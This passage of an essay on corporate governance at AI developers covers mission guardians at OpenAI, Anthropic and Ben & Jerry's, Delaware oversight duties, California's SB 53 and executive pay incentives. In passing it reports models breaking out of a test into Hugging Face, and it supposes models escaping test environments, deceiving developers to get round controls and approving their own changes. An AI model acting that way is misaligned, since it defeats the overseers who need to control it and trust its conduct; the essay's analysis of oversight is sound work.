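Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, made this argument in *Harvard Business Review* soon after OpenAI's board fired and reinstated Sam Altman. According to a December 2023 summary in *Board Agenda*, Tallarita thought that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both investors and executives. But he also thought that even creative structures would struggle to contain the profit motive, and that no corporate planner had yet found one that could.

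One reason is that independence removes a motive to favour profit but gives trustees no motive to defend the mission. A trustee who opposes a launch can expect angry employees, months of extra work and perhaps a lawsuit. If she lets it go ahead, she will probably hear no more about it unless something goes badly wrong. Tallarita suggested tying incentives to the social goal and having outsiders scrutinise the board's decisions.

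Guardians also depend on people who want the company to grow. Fried and Reiter collect several arguments for this from other scholars. Venture investors often pay in instalments, so they can withhold the next one until a company relaxes its safety rules. A technology partner can use its influence in the same way, and a founder the company needs can refuse to cooperate. Employees who own shares may care more about the share price than the mission. Two of these scholars, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, conclude that directors appointed to serve the public usually have so little financial leverage that their influence is "largely symbolic".

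Tallarita's best hope for private governance was to make safety profitable, so that investors would side with the guardians. He also wanted directors who saw the risks differently from the developers. The board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts for that, and the business people who replaced them might not be different enough either. He thought governments would have to handle catastrophic risks, because a board that waited until an AI system was uncontrollable could no longer switch it off.

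This argument is convincing about large sacrifices but weaker on small ones, because OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked the company to delay a model and, according to the committee's chair, met no resistance. A delay of a few weeks is a small sacrifice, so these requests don't show what would happen if the committee tried to cancel a major product.

### The case that guardians do too much

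Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They first argue that investors can replace an ordinary director who makes expensive mistakes, but not guardians who choose their own successors. Fiduciary duties don't make these guardians accountable to investors either, because at these companies the duties allow guardians to put the mission ahead of profit.

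Companies often make up for weak accountability with rewards, such as paying a chief executive in shares so that she gains when investors do. Fried and Reiter's second premise is that no such reward can work for an open-ended mission like benefiting humanity. Nobody can measure the benefit well enough to pay for it. A bonus for every cancelled release would lead to more cancellations, whether or not they made anyone safer.

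They conclude that guardians may harm investors without helping the mission, and may even set the mission back. They call this "double trouble" and argue that it happened at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman returned and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

The first premise is a little too strong for OpenAI, where state attorneys general can act against guardians who neglect the mission. But they would be much less likely to act against guardians who pursued it too eagerly, which is what worries Fried and Reiter. The second premise seems right, but it also applies to judges, who decide hard questions without bonuses. Unlike judges, though, guardians can often act in private, without publishing their reasons or facing an appeal to a higher court.

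Even if both premises are true, they show only that guardians can go wrong with little to stop them, not how often this will happen or that investors would look after the public better. Fried and Reiter themselves write that they don't know whether guardians like OpenAI's are good for society, so their argument depends mainly on the cases.

### The Ben & Jerry's experiment

Ben & Jerry's had been a listed company since 1984, and by 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to an unusual board, with two seats for Unilever and nine for independent directors who would elect their own successors. The merger agreement, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), barred Unilever from removing an independent director unless a majority of the independent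 directors asked for it in writing.

The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled everything else, including finance, operations and the appointment of the chief executive, who controlled the staff. The board could therefore forbid certain things, but no employee reported to it.

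This worked quietly for about twenty years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. By its own account, the board objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. There was often tension, and the directors sometimes considered suing, but outsiders heard little about it.

The public conflict began over sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. An Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. But Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so Zinger could not easily stop selling in the settlements while continuing to sell in Israel. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end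 of 2022.

The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that sentence against the board's wishes. The board, which had forced a decision but did not control the company's website, then told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

Whether the directors exceeded their mandate is debatable. Fried and Reiter think they did, because the company's listed priorities were matters such as sustainable farming and charitable giving, and its articles described the mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also referred to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities", which could cover almost any cause. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity is even broader.

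### How much did Unilever lose?

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion within a very short period. Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the shares fell 8 percent in the first week and lost $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Either loss would be far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

But much of the fall probably had other causes. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week. The news article that Fried and Reiter cite for the drop appeared three days after the announcement, and its headline linked the fall to rising commodity prices. Neither account compares Unilever's shares with those of similar companies facing the same costs, which would be necessary to separate the effect of the announcement from that of rising costs.

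The divestments are easier to trace. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone had $111 million in Unilever shares. Gioino puts the total at almost $1 billion, which was less than 1 percent of Unilever's roughly $150 billion market value. Sales of that size might embarrass a company but are unlikely to move its share price much for long.

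The departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, is also weak evidence. He announced in September 2022 that he would retire. By then his bid for a healthcare business owned by the drug company GSK had failed, and the activist investor Nelson Peltz had joined the board. Peltz had advised him to end the boycott, so the dispute may have contributed, but Unilever's poor performance would have put him under pressure anyway. The guardians certainly caused Unilever lawsuits, investigations and a lot of bad publicity, but it is unknown how many billions of dollars they cost the company.

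Fried may have a connection to this dispute. He discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes it covers, but he does not name the dispute or the side that hired him. This is a reason to check the paper's interpretation with some care, though it does not make the account wrong, and most of the facts come from court filings and news reports.

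### The reversal and the removal of the directors

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the West Bank. He had been a licensee who needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew, and now he owned the business. This was nearly the opposite of what the directors had intended, which was for the sales to stop.

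The board sued Unilever that July and got some concessions. In December, Unilever agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian cooperative and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The two sides then disagreed about the payments, and the board sued again in November 2024. It also accused Unilever of blocking its public statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied.

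Unilever had meanwhile decided to separate its whole ice cream division, which became the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. Fried and Reiter suggest that Unilever may have done this at least partly to get away from the guardians. That is possible, but Ben & Jerry's was only one of several brands in the division, and Unilever described the separation as an attempt to win back shareholders' confidence.

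The merger agreement barred the company's owner from removing independent directors, so the new owner, Magnum, quickly changed the rules on who could be one. It imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. It also required directors to sign its code of business conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By January 2026 six of the board's eight members had left, and the other two had links to the owners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

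In August 2026 a federal judge, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth. He found that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include a right to sue on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue for the missed payments (Claims Journal, 2026, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*). A court may therefore still decide that Magnum removed them unlawfully, but they have already been out of office for most of a year.

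Days later the company named three new independent directors. *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026) describes their experience in areas such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech. Cohen objected that the company had added them improperly and was trying to undermine the mission's independence, while a spokesperson said that the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). The company formally has guardians again, but the previous guardians did not control the process that appointed them, which makes it hard to call the new ones independent of the owner.

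The owner also controlled the charity's funding. Unilever cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, after a dispute over an audit. The charity will suspend its work at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum* (2026). Magnum accuses Mittal of fostering a toxic culture, as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports. The charity rejects the owners' earlier allegations against her, and she has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation.

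The case supports Fried and Reiter's claim that guardians can start a fight that hurts investors and still fails to achieve what the guardians wanted. It supports Tallarita's side nearly as well, because the guardians lost to an owner that controlled the staff and the money and could rewrite the rules. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) gives a more favourable account, finding that the independent board had been "surprisingly resilient" in protecting the mission and more effective than the promises in the contract. That was a fair judgment of the first 25 years, but Magnum removed the directors only months after the article appeared.

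These details suggest that a guardian at an AI company needs an express right to sue, a budget the company cannot cut off, and control over the rules on who may serve. The OpenAI Foundation is better placed than the ice cream directors were because it owns a large stake and chooses the whole board. Anthropic's trustees own no valuable shares they could sell to pay for a lawsuit.

### Are there only three such companies?

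Fried and Reiter say that Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies to have combined outside investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start. They exclude Patagonia, Mozilla and the German engineering group Bosch because they have no outside investors. They also exclude the chocolate maker Hershey and the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk because the bodies that control them want the business to make money.

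Whether the list is complete depends on how sharply a guardian's mission must conflict with profit to count. The news and data company Thomson Reuters has public shareholders, but a separate company holds a special share that can outvote them to protect the independence of its journalism. The ordinary shareholders don't elect the people who control that share. Honest reporting can lose the company customers, so this guardian's mission seems to conflict with profit at times. Fried and Reiter could reply that the conflict is usually mild because accurate news is also what Reuters sells. If so, the list has three entries partly because they count only severe conflicts, and that standard will tend to leave out arrangements that have worked.

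Anthropic also doesn't fit the group neatly. Its trust's purpose includes the company's profits, so its trustees never have to ignore investors. It is a little more like Hershey, and a little less like OpenAI, than a single category suggests.

### Hershey, Novo Nordisk and foundation-owned companies

A charitable trust that supports a school for children holds roughly 80 percent of Hershey's votes. The trustees choose their own successors and elect every Hershey director. But as Fried and Reiter explain, the school depends on money from Hershey, so the trustees would breach their duty if they let the directors sacrifice profit for other causes. Hershey's other shareholders also mostly want the company to put profit first.

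Even so, the arrangement has caused one expensive conflict. In 2002 the trustees decided to sell the company so that the school would not depend on a single investment. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the town of Hershey, and the trustees gave up the sale. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, whose 2008 study Fried and Reiter cite, estimated from share price movements before and after these events that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The guardians here were willing to do what suited investors, and an elected official stopped them for the sake of local jobs. California's agreement with OpenAI, which begins with a promise to keep the company's headquarters in the state, could tempt state officials to put local jobs first too.

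Novo Nordisk's controlling foundation has four stated objectives. The first is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and the others are to support medical research, diabetes research in Danish hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. The other three require a steady flow of money from the company. Fried and Reiter quote the scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who conclude that the foundation controls Novo Nordisk "primarily for profit".

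Events in 2025 fit that description. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen steeply. In October the foundation demanded faster and broader changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and in November shareholders elected the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board. The foundation holds about three quarters of the votes, so the other shareholders could not have stopped this. A guardian can evidently act decisively when it has enough votes and its aim is to restore the business. We know less about what the foundation would do if its mission required the company to stop selling its best product.

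Denmark has many foundation-owned companies, so researchers can study them in larger numbers. Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and Kuhn (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, found that these companies changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. The survival result needs care because a foundation that will not sell protects its company from takeovers, a common way for companies to disappear. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already doing well.

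Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared 113 Danish foundation-owned companies over 2003–2008. They scored how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's, and found that companies with more separation performed better financially. This is a mild argument against OpenAI's overlapping boards and in favour of Anthropic's practice of electing directors who are not trustees, but the study did not directly measure how well the foundations served their charitable purposes.

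These results probably do not carry over to decisions in which mission and profit conflict sharply. A Danish foundation that runs its company well will have more to give to hospitals. The OpenAI Foundation also has more to give away when its company prospers, but its mission may require it to halt the product that makes the money. The Danish evidence does counter the narrower objection that a company will decay if nobody with a personal financial stake controls it, because many companies have done well for decades under owners with no such stake.

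### What three cases can show

The cases show that mission guardians can do too little or too much, but not how often they fail. The record includes two meltdowns among three companies, but also about twenty years at Ben & Jerry's without a public fight. If the directors' account of the Waterbury factory is right, they changed a decision that mattered a great deal to one town, and hardly anyone outside the company noticed. Guardians often succeed in private, while newspapers report their failures, so any count based on public events will make them look worse than they are.

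We also can't observe what would have happened without guardians. Some of the safety-minded researchers who left OpenAI after the failed dismissal might have left even if the directors had kept Altman and said nothing, since at least two of the people involved already distrusted him. If OpenAI had not had a nonprofit, the attorneys general would have had nobody to negotiate with in 2025, so the structure that failed in 2023 also made the later safety terms possible.

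AI also carries greater risks than ice cream. A mistaken boycott can lose an owner money and goodwill, but a mistaken model release could harm people who never dealt with the company. It may be reasonable to accept a higher chance of guardians doing too much when the harm from doing too little is so much larger. Investors might still refuse to fund a company on those terms. Gioino notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati adopted guardians when they left OpenAI to start their own companies.

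### Does a failsafe help?

Fried and Reiter think the best feature of Anthropic's arrangement was its original failsafe, which let a large majority of shareholders overrule the trustees. Guardians who know that investors can dismiss them will avoid unreasonable demands, so investors should rarely need to use that power. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

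The Ben & Jerry's case provides a second argument for a failsafe. The company's independent directors were not subject to a formal failsafe, and after years of litigation the owner removed them by changing the eligibility rules. Investors who have no lawful way to remove guardians will probably improvise one. A published removal procedure with a high threshold might protect guardians better than a promise that nobody can ever remove them.

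The main objection is that the mere possibility of a failsafe vote may make guardians yield. Suppose Anthropic's trustees wanted their directors to oppose the release of the drug-design model. If they expected a large majority to end the trust over it, they might settle for a short delay and a few more tests. Outsiders would see that no one had ever challenged the trust, and might conclude that the arrangement was working. Fried and Reiter accept that the failsafe makes it more likely that guardians will do too little.

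Defenders of the failsafe argue that a large majority of investors would not remove guardians when humanity was really at risk, and that even investors who wanted to might fear public criticism or government intervention. This is reassuring only if everyone can recognise the danger in time. Before an accident, people usually disagree about whether a risk is real, and investors who stand to lose billions have a strong reason to believe it isn't. The guardians' judgment matters most in those cases, but the failsafe gives the final decision to investors, whose judgment the company had decided not to rely on.

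Anthropic's stock-market listing has weakened the original case for the failsafe. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees now control the failsafe, it does less to protect outside investors from unreasonable trustees and more to protect managers from the trustees who are supposed to check them. Fried acknowledged before the listing that nobody had tested the arrangement under pressure.

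A waiting period might keep much of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. If a vote to end the trust took effect only after six months, trustees could support a three-month delay without losing their powers halfway through, while shareholders could still end a long campaign they thought unreasonable. The trustees would also have time to explain their reasons publicly, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. But a waiting period would not have stopped OpenAI's staff from threatening to leave, since they could do that without a vote.

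## Managers: the duty to oversee and the pull of pay

Directors, trustees and safety committees can act only on what managers tell them. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's staff seem to have let the test continue without asking the board. A duty that binds only directors does little in such a case. Delaware law partly addresses this problem through the oversight duty, which requires both directors and officers to set up reporting systems for serious risks and respond to warnings. But courts enforce it only in extreme cases, and managers' pay can give them a reason to treat a warning as less serious than it is.

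### How the duty developed

The duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to settle accusations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Its directors said they had not known. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to make sure information about legal compliance reaches it.

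Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's idea. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Shareholders sued its directors but lost because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had failed. The court also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* explains that directors can therefore still have to pay damages for failing in that duty, even if the company's charter excuses them from paying damages for carelessness.

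For years shareholders almost never got past the first stage of such a case. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the Texas ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015 its products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received test results showing contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes did not mention the results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the directors should have had a way of hearing about it.

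The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The D&O Diary (2026) notes that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors received no regular safety reports, and that they failed to act after the first crash. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty to oversee to officers. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment among staff and committing it himself. Laster, who later decided the Meta case, held that officers must watch for trouble in their own areas and report serious warnings upward. The head of security at an AI company would therefore have to tell the chief executive or the board about a model that keeps escaping its test environment. Shareholders must still prove that the officer acted in bad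 faith.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant must show either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system for a central risk, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. In both cases she must also show that they knew they were failing to do their job. A weak system or a misjudged warning is not enough, and Allen called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

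She also has to set out specific facts before the court will let her demand internal emails or question witnesses. Shareholders can ask to inspect some company records first, which is how the omissions in Blue Bell's minutes came to light. But in 2025 Delaware largely limited these requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If engineers discussed an alarming result only in a chat channel, a shareholder would probably never see that discussion.

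Most cases fail at this early stage. Almost every large company has a committee, a compliance officer and a quarterly report, so its directors can usually show that they tried. The claims that survive tend to involve a board that had no oversight system or one that received repeated warnings. Stanford Law School gives the example of AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor whose directors ignored years of warnings about an illegal repackaging business, including a subpoena from the Department of Justice. The company paid $885 million in penalties.

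Both OpenAI and Anthropic have board-level safety committees, so a lawsuit claiming that either company had no oversight system at all would be weak. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose a law requiring AI startups to have such a committee. The law would help most at companies whose boards rarely discuss safety. It would also give their directors a better defence in court, because they could point to the committee.

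The obstacles are slightly lower at a public benefit corporation because a shareholder with very few shares could probably bring an oversight claim. Delaware's minimum shareholding applies to suits over the balancing duty, and an oversight claim is an ordinary loyalty claim. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's oversight cases do not bind its board.

### Breaking the law and taking risks

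The duty to oversee is mainly about obeying the law. In 2009 Chandler, the judge in the craigslist case, dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors should have foreseen the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The mortgages were a bad investment, but they were legal. If courts punished boards for failing to foresee business losses, the business judgment rule would give directors very little protection.

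Shareholders brought a similar claim after hackers used software from the company SolarWinds to break into thousands of its customers' networks. Although cybersecurity was central to the company's business, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith and no law had required the particular precautions they wanted.

There is some disagreement about how much room that decision leaves. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, cites it for the view that the duty can extend beyond legal risks if the company relies on the activity to an extraordinary degree, the risk is pervasive, and non-binding standards call for action. AI safety would fit that description well. But the shareholders lost the case, so it is weak support for anyone who wants to sue.

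Suppose the directors in the earlier example read that their drug-design model had given useful advice about a dangerous virus, and released the model anyway. If no law forbade the release, the risk they took was lawful, however large. They learned of the danger because of the oversight duty, but that duty did not govern what they did next.

### What California and New York have changed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some safety promises into legal obligations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Latham & Watkins, these developers must design, implement and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in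 damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological weapon.

A company that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law. Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* adds that the framework must cover the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. So if the drug-design company had promised to test for advice about viruses and its board knowingly let managers skip the test, shareholders could argue that the directors had allowed illegal conduct. Before 2026, the directors could have called the same decision a business risk.

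SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on catastrophic risks report concerns anonymously, and to share those reports at least quarterly with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. This may matter more for oversight than the published framework does, because a researcher's warning can reach directors and officers without going through her manager. Abrams (2025) expects internal complaints and whistleblower protections to create records that could support oversight suits.

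New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A single late report would hardly prove that directors acted in bad faith, but a board that heard about late reports every quarter and did nothing would face a much greater risk of liability.

The two laws give a claimant limited help because each company writes its own framework. A company that promises to "consider appropriate testing" is harder to sue than one that promises a specific test, so the threat of oversight suits gives company lawyers a reason to write vaguer promises. California also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. If the framework allowed the directors to release the drug-design model after reading the results, they would have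 obeyed SB 53.

California's reporting rules also have gaps. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts separately, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Unless the models that broke into Hugging Face did that, OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. The law might not apply at all to a developer that learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

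The sums at stake are also small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Damages in an oversight suit compensate the company for its own losses, so if the only loss were a $1 million fine, few lawyers would take the case. They would become interested after a disaster that cost the company billions. The main value of these laws before then is probably the advice that company lawyers give to boards, since directors take "this would be illegal" more seriously than "this would be unwise". (Illinois will add yearly outside audits from 2028.)

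### Has anyone sued an AI developer?

Nobody appears to have brought an oversight claim over catastrophic AI risk. The most detailed attempt to apply the duty to frontier developers, a Stanford Law School analysis, reports no such case and concentrates on AI systems that rewrite the code or training methods by which they improve, with little human review. A board could lose the ability to oversee such a system if engineers turned off the logs to save money or let the model approve its own changes.

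In the article's strongest scenario, someone tells the directors that a design choice will make the system impossible to monitor, and the directors go ahead without asking for adequate controls. That would come close to the conscious failure that courts require for liability. A future claimant could quote Anthropic's warning to investors about losing visibility into its own processes as evidence that the directors knew of the problem. The directors could answer that people acting in bad faith do not usually publish their worries in a prospectus, and at present the directors would probably win.

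The article also distinguishes a board that nobody told about its obligations under SB 53 from one that knew about them and ignored them. Both have a governance problem, but only the second has acted in bad faith. This gives directors an awkward incentive, because they are safest from liability if they set up a respectable committee and it reports nothing alarming to them.

The closest real case concerned privacy. Shareholders accused Meta's directors of knowingly letting Facebook break a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission about users' data, and the two sides settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial. The case reached trial partly because the shareholders could point to a specific legal obligation that the company had allegedly broken. SB 53 could provide such an obligation in an AI case.

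The Hugging Face incident shows that large gaps would remain. OpenAI already had a safety committee. An officer who heard the early warnings and honestly thought they were minor made a mistake but did not act in bad faith. The law can do little about an honest mistake, even when the person making it would lose a lot of money by reaching a different conclusion.

### A manager with two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the problem with such rewards in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They imagined an employee who divides her effort between several tasks, only some of which her employer can measure. Because effort on one task makes effort on another harder for her, a bonus for the measurable task makes her work more on that task and less on the others. They note that when schools pay teachers by pupils' test scores, lessons in creative thinking may suffer.

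Suppose an executive at an AI company has ten days to divide between preparing a product launch and checking the model's safety. Each day spent on the launch adds $1 million to profit. The first day spent on safety reduces the expected harm to the public by $5 million, the second by $4.5 million, and so on down to $0.5 million for the tenth. The board can measure profit but not the reduction in harm, so it pays her a share of profit.

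She also cares about harm to the public as if she bore 0.2 percent of it herself. The first safety day is therefore worth $10,000 to her, the second $9,000, and so on down to $1,000 for the tenth. If she receives 0.25 percent of profit, each product day earns her $2,500. She spends eight days on safety, because the eighth is worth $3,000 to her and the ninth only $2,000. If the board triples her share to 0.75 percent, each product day earns her $7,500, and she spends only three days on safety, because the fourth is worth $7,000 to her.

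| Her share of profit | Days on safety | Days on the launch | Profit | Expected harm avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat salary) | 10 | 0 | $0 | $27.5 million | $27.5 million |
| 0.25 percent | 8 | 2 | $2 million | $26 million | $28 million |
| 0.75 percent | 3 | 7 | $7 million | $13.5 million | $20.5 million |

The board would see profit rise from $2 million to $7 million and might conclude that the bigger bonus had worked, although the expected harm to the public would have risen by $12.5 million without anyone measuring it. In this example, a flat salary does almost as well as the best bonus. This matches one of Holmström and Milgrom's main results, that when an important task is hard to measure, it can be best to pay no bonus even for the task that is easy to measure.

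The result depends heavily on how much the executive cares about the public. If she did not care at all, any share of profit would lead her to spend no days on safety, so choosing the right person may matter as much as setting the right bonus. Safety work and commercial work may also compete less in practice than in this example. If careful testing makes a model easier to sell to hospitals and banks, a share of profit will encourage some testing.

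Shares create a slightly different incentive from a yearly bonus. Their price should fall if investors expect an accident that will cost the company money, so an executive who must hold her shares for ten years has a reason to prevent one. But the price does not reflect harm the company will never have to pay for, such as a disaster nobody can trace to its model or one too large for it to compensate.

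### How companies reward directors and chief executives

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita examine what American companies pay their leaders for. They argue that directors and chief executives have strong reasons not to help employees, customers or the public at shareholders' expense. Much of their pay comes in shares, and their next job usually depends on their record with investors. This is a serious problem for the balancing duty, because a law that lets directors consider these other groups does not change those rewards.

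Some companies have added other goals to the pay formula. In a 2022 paper, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, and found that about half had included environmental or social measures in their chief executive's pay for 2020. Among companies that disclosed how much these measures counted, most based between 1.5 and 3 percent of total pay on them. Outsiders could rarely tell whether the targets were demanding.

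The paper warns that such bonuses may do harm, for the reason Holmström and Milgrom gave. A company can measure only a few parts of what it does for the public, and a bonus for those parts will draw attention away from the rest. An AI executive paid for the number of safety tests completed would have a reason to run many easy ones. The paper's evidence comes from conventional companies, and investors do not choose OpenAI's board or most of Anthropic's. But executives at both companies may still expect to work elsewhere one day.

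### Anthropic's equal shares and revocable pledges

Dario Amodei's pay for 2025 was about $18 million, in the middle of the range for heads of large technology companies, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026). His fortune depends much more on the shares he already has. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists his stake at roughly 1.4 percent of the company as of September 30. At the offering price, that stake was worth about $20 billion, without subtracting any shares he sold in the offering or the cost of exercising his options.

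On those figures, the six-month delay of the drug-design model would have cost the $1.5 trillion company $5 billion and him about $67 million. His yearly salary is $1.4 million. He may well be willing to lose $67 million to prevent an epidemic, but if the test results were unclear, the potential loss would give him an incentive to read them optimistically.

Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Anthropic pays each founder the same. Chris Olah, who leads research on how models work internally, earns as much as the chief executive. Equal pay removes a common financial incentive for founders to move from research into sales, but all seven still gain when the share price rises.

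In 2026 the company also gave Dario and Daniela Amodei new share units, worth about $244 million each at the offering price, which they receive over several years if they stay. These units add little to their financial interest in the share price, because they have stakes of around $20 billion. Gerut contrasts the units with SpaceX's awards to Elon Musk of 1.3 billion shares, which depend on SpaceX's market value and on either a human colony on Mars or data centres in space. In the two-task model, Musk's awards are a very large bonus for the tasks SpaceX can measure.

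The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their shares changes this calculation. If Amodei already thinks of that money as gone, the delay would cost him about $13 million, and his stake in the company's profit would in effect fall from 1.4 percent to 0.28 percent. In the example, the same drop would lead the executive to spend eight days on safety instead of none. The example's numbers are invented, and the founder of a company devoted to safety presumably cares more about the public than she does, but the pledge should still weaken his profit motive.

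The size of this effect depends on what he wants to do with the money. Someone who plans to pay for malaria treatment with his shares has a good reason to want a high share price, as the OpenAI Foundation does. The pledge also isn't binding. Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei's 80% pledge is 'voluntary, revocable', Anthropic says*, checked it against the company's filing, and Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, adds that the timing and recipients of the gifts are uncertain.

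The founders could make the pledge much stronger by handing most of the shares to independent charities now. They would still control the company. A charity that sold the shares and bought something else would have no further interest in Anthropic's price. The founders would have a lasting reason to care about it only through the fifth they had kept. (Other employees own shares too, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic worries about what sudden wealth will do to their commitment.)

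### Altman's missing shares

Sam Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Vanity Fair he has a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment. On paper, this arrangement is the industry's closest match to Holmström and Milgrom's flat salary. A delay that cost OpenAI's investors $5 billion would cost him almost nothing through his stake in the company.

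Altman now calls the arrangement a mistake, because people do not trust a chief executive who seems to have no financial motive. They have some reason to be suspicious, since his stakes in OpenAI's business partners, such as Cerebras, may gain value when OpenAI grows faster. He also said he does the job because it is the most interesting and has the most impact, and that a desire for power "would be closer to true" than money as an explanation. Someone with those motives may be as eager to be first as someone with $20 billion in shares.

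He also said that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price after listing, even if the price "falls a lot". That promise is a little easier to believe because he owns no shares, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to the executives who report to him and do own shares.

### Paying for safety

Little public evidence suggests that either company ties executives' pay to safety. Reuters and Gerut describe conditions on the Amodeis' new awards that concern staying at the company and its listing. Neither mentions a safety condition, though news reports could easily leave out a small one. OpenAI does not publish comparable details.

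Microsoft has tried something similar for cybersecurity. In June 2024, after hackers had broken into the company's systems, its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that a third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on their cybersecurity work. A board committee judges that work, so executives cannot earn the money just by meeting a numerical target. This partly avoids the two-task problem, but the committee has to know enough to judge the work, and much of its information comes from those same executives.

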